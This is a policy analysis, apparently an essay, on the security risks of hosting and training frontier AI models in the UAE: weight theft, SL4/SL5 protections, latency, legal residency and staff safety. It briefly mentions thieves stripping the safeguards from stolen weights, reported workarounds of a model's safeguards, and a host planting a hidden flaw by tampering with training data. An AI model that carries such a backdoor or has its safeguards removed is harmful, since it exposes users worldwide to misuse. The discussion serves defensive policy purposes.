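The usual objection to open models in the Gulf is about influence, not theft. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. *If Compute is the New Oil*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes China as the leader in open-source models. But a ban on running these models in the UAE would be hard to enforce, since anyone there can download them. American companies would do better to release open models that Emirati customers prefer.

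### Older closed models

OpenAI already runs closed models in the UAE. Since August 2026, eligible business, education and public-sector customers have been able to choose "inference residency", which means that AI chips inside the country compute the answers. That month, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed only GPT-5.2 for the UAE, although the company had previewed its newer GPT-5.6 series in June. By late October, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna there instead. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Luna as the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models and Sol as the flagship. OpenAI may have chosen the models it hosts in the UAE because they need fewer chips, not because it feared theft, but in either case a thief would not get its best model.

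Closed models quickly lose value to a thief, because open models catch up in about a year. Rebuilding an old model also takes less computing power over time. Egan (2025) writes in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the think tank CNAS, that better methods halve the amount needed to train an equivalent model about every eight months. After two years, a rival would need about an eighth of the original amount.

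Age is only a rough guide, though. Luna is small but recent, so its weights might reveal newer training methods than a larger, older model's would. An old model might still be unusually good at something dangerous, such as finding software flaws. Before sending a model to the UAE, its developer should compare it with the best open models on dangerous tasks like this, since an average score could hide an important lead. The developer should also consider whether a thief could use the old weights to find weaknesses that its newer models share.

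At a minimum, an American company should run the machines that host an older model, keep the decryption keys outside the UAE, use confidential computing, and be able to shut the machines down from abroad. Training code and newer models should stay off the site. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) would be a sensible target for these defenses, but it might not stop the site's owner, so a developer should send only models whose theft it could tolerate.

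### Current frontier models

Anyone who stole the weights of a current model would gain its full year's lead over open models and could remove its safeguards. The US government takes the misuse of such models seriously. In June 2026, it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models days after their release. Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American companies (South China Morning Post, 2026, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*).

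Protecting a current model from the UAE would take security close to SL5, so current models should generally be kept out of the country. The only reasonable exception would be a small service, perhaps for a few dozen emergency planners, in a secure inference data center that an American company controlled.

A legal arrangement would help less. CSIS describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", where foreign governments and companies would keep control of their data and systems under their own national laws. This could protect a developer from an Emirati court order if the UAE kept its word, but it would not stop a technician from secretly attaching a device to a server.

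A developer could also keep part of the model in the United States, so that no complete copy was ever in the UAE, but the model would then be too slow for most uses. Each token would have to make a round trip across the Atlantic before the model could start on the next, which would limit it to fewer than ten tokens a second.

### Serving Emirati users from abroad

Running the whole model abroad adds much less delay, because the question and answer each cross the cable only once. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. Abu Dhabi is roughly 5,000 kilometers from Frankfurt and 11,000 from the US East Coast, so a round trip takes at least 50 milliseconds to Germany and 110 to the United States. Real cables follow longer routes, which might double these times. A 500-token answer takes ten seconds to produce at 50 tokens a second, so someone typing questions to a chatbot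 would hardly notice an extra tenth or fifth of a second at the start.

The delay matters more in a spoken conversation, where a short pause can feel awkward. It also adds up for software agents that make many requests one after another. An agent that made 200 requests from Abu Dhabi, each a fifth of a second slower, would lose 40 seconds, which would be annoying in a short task but unimportant in one that took an hour.

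Some customers need their data processed in the UAE for legal reasons. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reports that rules requiring data to stay in the country are spreading across government, healthcare and finance. But OpenAI acknowledges that even when the model runs locally, computers abroad may still handle logins, route requests or extract text from uploaded documents. A hospital or ministry with strict rules could use an older model inside the UAE for confidential records and a newer one abroad for everything else.

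Emirati organizations adopted AI without waiting for OpenAI to guarantee local processing. In January 2026, OpenAI guaranteed this only in the United States and Europe, according to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025, later updated). By then, Microsoft had already ranked the UAE first in the world for AI use per person, with 59.4% of the population using generative AI. This evidence is only suggestive, because Microsoft had AI chips in the country at the time.

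Users served from abroad depend on undersea cables. CSIS notes that damage to four Red Sea cables in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Local data centers have been no safer. The Straits Times reports that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after Iranian drones hit its buildings. Replacing a building full of chips also takes much longer than sending traffic around a broken cable, which internet companies can often do.

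The UAE's loss of control is the hardest drawback to reduce. After the American block in June, Emirati leaders have good reason to worry that Washington could cut off a service they depend on. Hosting a closed model locally would not prevent this if the developer kept the keys in the United States, because the developer could still switch the model off. The UAE could remove that power only by getting the keys or a usable copy of the weights, which the developer has to prevent. Open models are therefore the best way to meet the UAE's wish for independence, even if they are somewhat less capable.

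### Training new models

Training models in the UAE would expose the most to theft. A thief could get a new model before its release, along with the code, data and unpublished methods behind it. Developers save copies of the weights throughout training, and a late one may be nearly as good as the finished model. Training also requires more engineers to have close access than running a model does. Brookings groups training with the use of AI for a developer's own research, so a company should apply the same caution to unreleased models that its researchers use.

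The host could also sabotage the model. Someone who secretly changed the training data or code might give it a hidden flaw, which the developer could then carry into products used worldwide. Keeping the decryption keys in the United States would not protect against tampering during training.

The main benefits of training in the UAE are electricity, money and room to build. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and an International Energy Agency estimate that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centers. Equipment is another constraint, since imports met 71% of American demand for large power transformers in 2023.

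But the war with Iran has weakened the financial case for building data centers in the Gulf. The Just Security analysis assumed a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year. Under these assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. For a $30 billion project such as Stargate UAE, the insurance would cost $150 million a year.

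Training doesn't have to happen near users, so a developer that can't get enough power in the United States can look at many other countries. Egan recommends keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and names Australia and Britain as partners that could help relieve American shortages. Allies can spy too, but a developer could at least look for a site where the head of national security doesn't control the landlord.

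Some training in the UAE would still be reasonable. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights anyway and keeps its most valuable methods off the site, a thief gains only a head start. Emirati companies could also adapt open models for Arabic speakers or local industries.

A training site is easier to isolate than one that serves a chatbot. But to train its best models in the UAE, a developer would still need an SL5 building that G42 didn't own or maintain, with staff the United States could vet, and the UAE has no such site.

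### Evidence that would change the answer

The companies running the data centers could provide much of the evidence that outsiders lack.

| Type of model | Reason to relax the conditions | Reason to tighten them |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | None needed | Signs that someone altered a running model or read customers' data |
| Older closed models | Open models match the hosted model on dangerous tasks | The model can do harm that no open model can, or someone makes unexplained requests for keys |
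| Current frontier models | Independent testers with the landlord's access fail to extract the weights | Researchers find a way to read the chips' protected memory, or G42 staff enter server rooms without an escort |
| Training runs | An SL5 site outside G42's control passes several years of inspections | Inspectors find altered equipment at any Emirati data center |

The most informative evidence would come from a staged theft of the model weights. The testers would need the advantages that a host state has, including building plans, door keys, time alone with a machine and help from someone on the maintenance staff. A test limited to hacking from outside would be of little use in judging the danger from the host state. If one team failed to steal the weights, that would not prove they were safe, but it would be much better evidence than a year without a known theft.

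OpenAI and G42 could answer simpler questions without revealing sensitive details. They could say who controls the doors and cameras at Stargate UAE, where OpenAI keeps the keys, and whether it can shut down the machines without G42's help.

### Protecting employees

A developer that keeps every copy of its weights in the United States can still expose them through an office in Abu Dhabi. If an engineer there can log in to the company's US systems, an attacker may be able to use that engineer's account to reach the weights. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, including nearly 100 engineers, some of whom develop new products. Such work doesn't require access to model weights, but a company has to set up its engineers' accounts so that they don't provide it.

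The safest arrangement is to give the Emirati site its own login system, with no route from it to the weights or training code at home. Software suppliers and contractors need similar limits. Microsoft counted 1,400 partner firms in the UAE, employing nearly 45,000 people, and an attacker could look for the weakest of them.

Visiting staff should carry phones and laptops that the company lends them for the trip and inspects afterward. The company should suspend their authority to approve access to weights until they return. People who can release decryption keys should avoid traveling to the UAE if possible, because the police could detain them.

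Phones need protection at home too. Installing updates quickly helps, and so does Lockdown Mode, an iPhone setting that turns off features attackers often exploit. The company should help employees and their families do both, since Project Raven also hacked its targets' relatives.

Staff who live in the UAE face pressure that visitors can mostly escape by leaving. Just Security describes the country's labor market as based on migration, so many technical workers presumably depend on the state for permission to stay. A company can protect them by ensuring they cannot copy weights or obtain keys, and by telling the authorities this in advance so that officials have less reason to threaten them. Employees also need instructions for handling a government demand, a lawyer to call, and a promise that the company will support them and their families if they refuse.

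These rules should depend on a person's location and access, not nationality. An Emirati engineer in California has no more physical access to a server in Abu Dhabi than an American colleague does, and Project Raven showed that a foreign government can hire Americans too.

### Tying the Gulf to American technology

Supporters of hosting AI in the Gulf think the larger danger is that the region will turn to China. CSIS argues that American data centers would make Gulf states more dependent on US technology and help spread it to Africa and Asia. For example, the UAE has committed $1 billion to AI infrastructure and services in Africa. OpenAI presents Stargate UAE as a way to help a friendly government build its own AI capacity in coordination with the US government, while bringing Emirati investment to the United States. OpenAI and Microsoft also stand to earn money from these projects.

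Chavez thinks the Gulf partnerships could become examples for other countries, but warns that without effective governance they might be American in name only. Critics of the July export rule write in Just Security that Washington has given away control over computing power, which may be one of its most valuable assets in the coming years. They expect Saudi Arabia, Israel and others to ask for the same terms. Before the current agreements, Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that the more computing power is abroad, the less influence the United States has over whether people use it responsibly.

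Egan takes a position between the two. She supports secure American-backed data centers in the Gulf but wants partners there to have computing capacity below the most advanced level. She also recommends helping them get useful AI applications, which would reduce their demand for frontier systems of their own.

The supporters make a good case for selling chips and AI services to the UAE, but a much weaker one for putting the best models' weights there. An Emirati bank that uses an American model hosted in Frankfurt depends on American technology at least as much as one that uses the same model hosted in Abu Dhabi. And if Bresnick is right, building the data center doesn't ensure that customers will choose American models. The best argument for hosting frontier models in the UAE is that the country might otherwise prefer a Chinese partner. But the UAE would still receive American chips and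 services that few Chinese offers could match, and it could run older American models at home.

US officials could support the partnership while protecting the most valuable weights. Transformer described an earlier idea called "conditional compute sharing", under which foreign data centers would get American chips if they met security standards. BIS could revive part of that idea when G42's approval expires in April 2027. The agency could bar closed models from machines that G42 runs itself unless the model's developer agrees. It could also require a simulated attempt to steal the weights before any company places a current frontier model in a G42 building.
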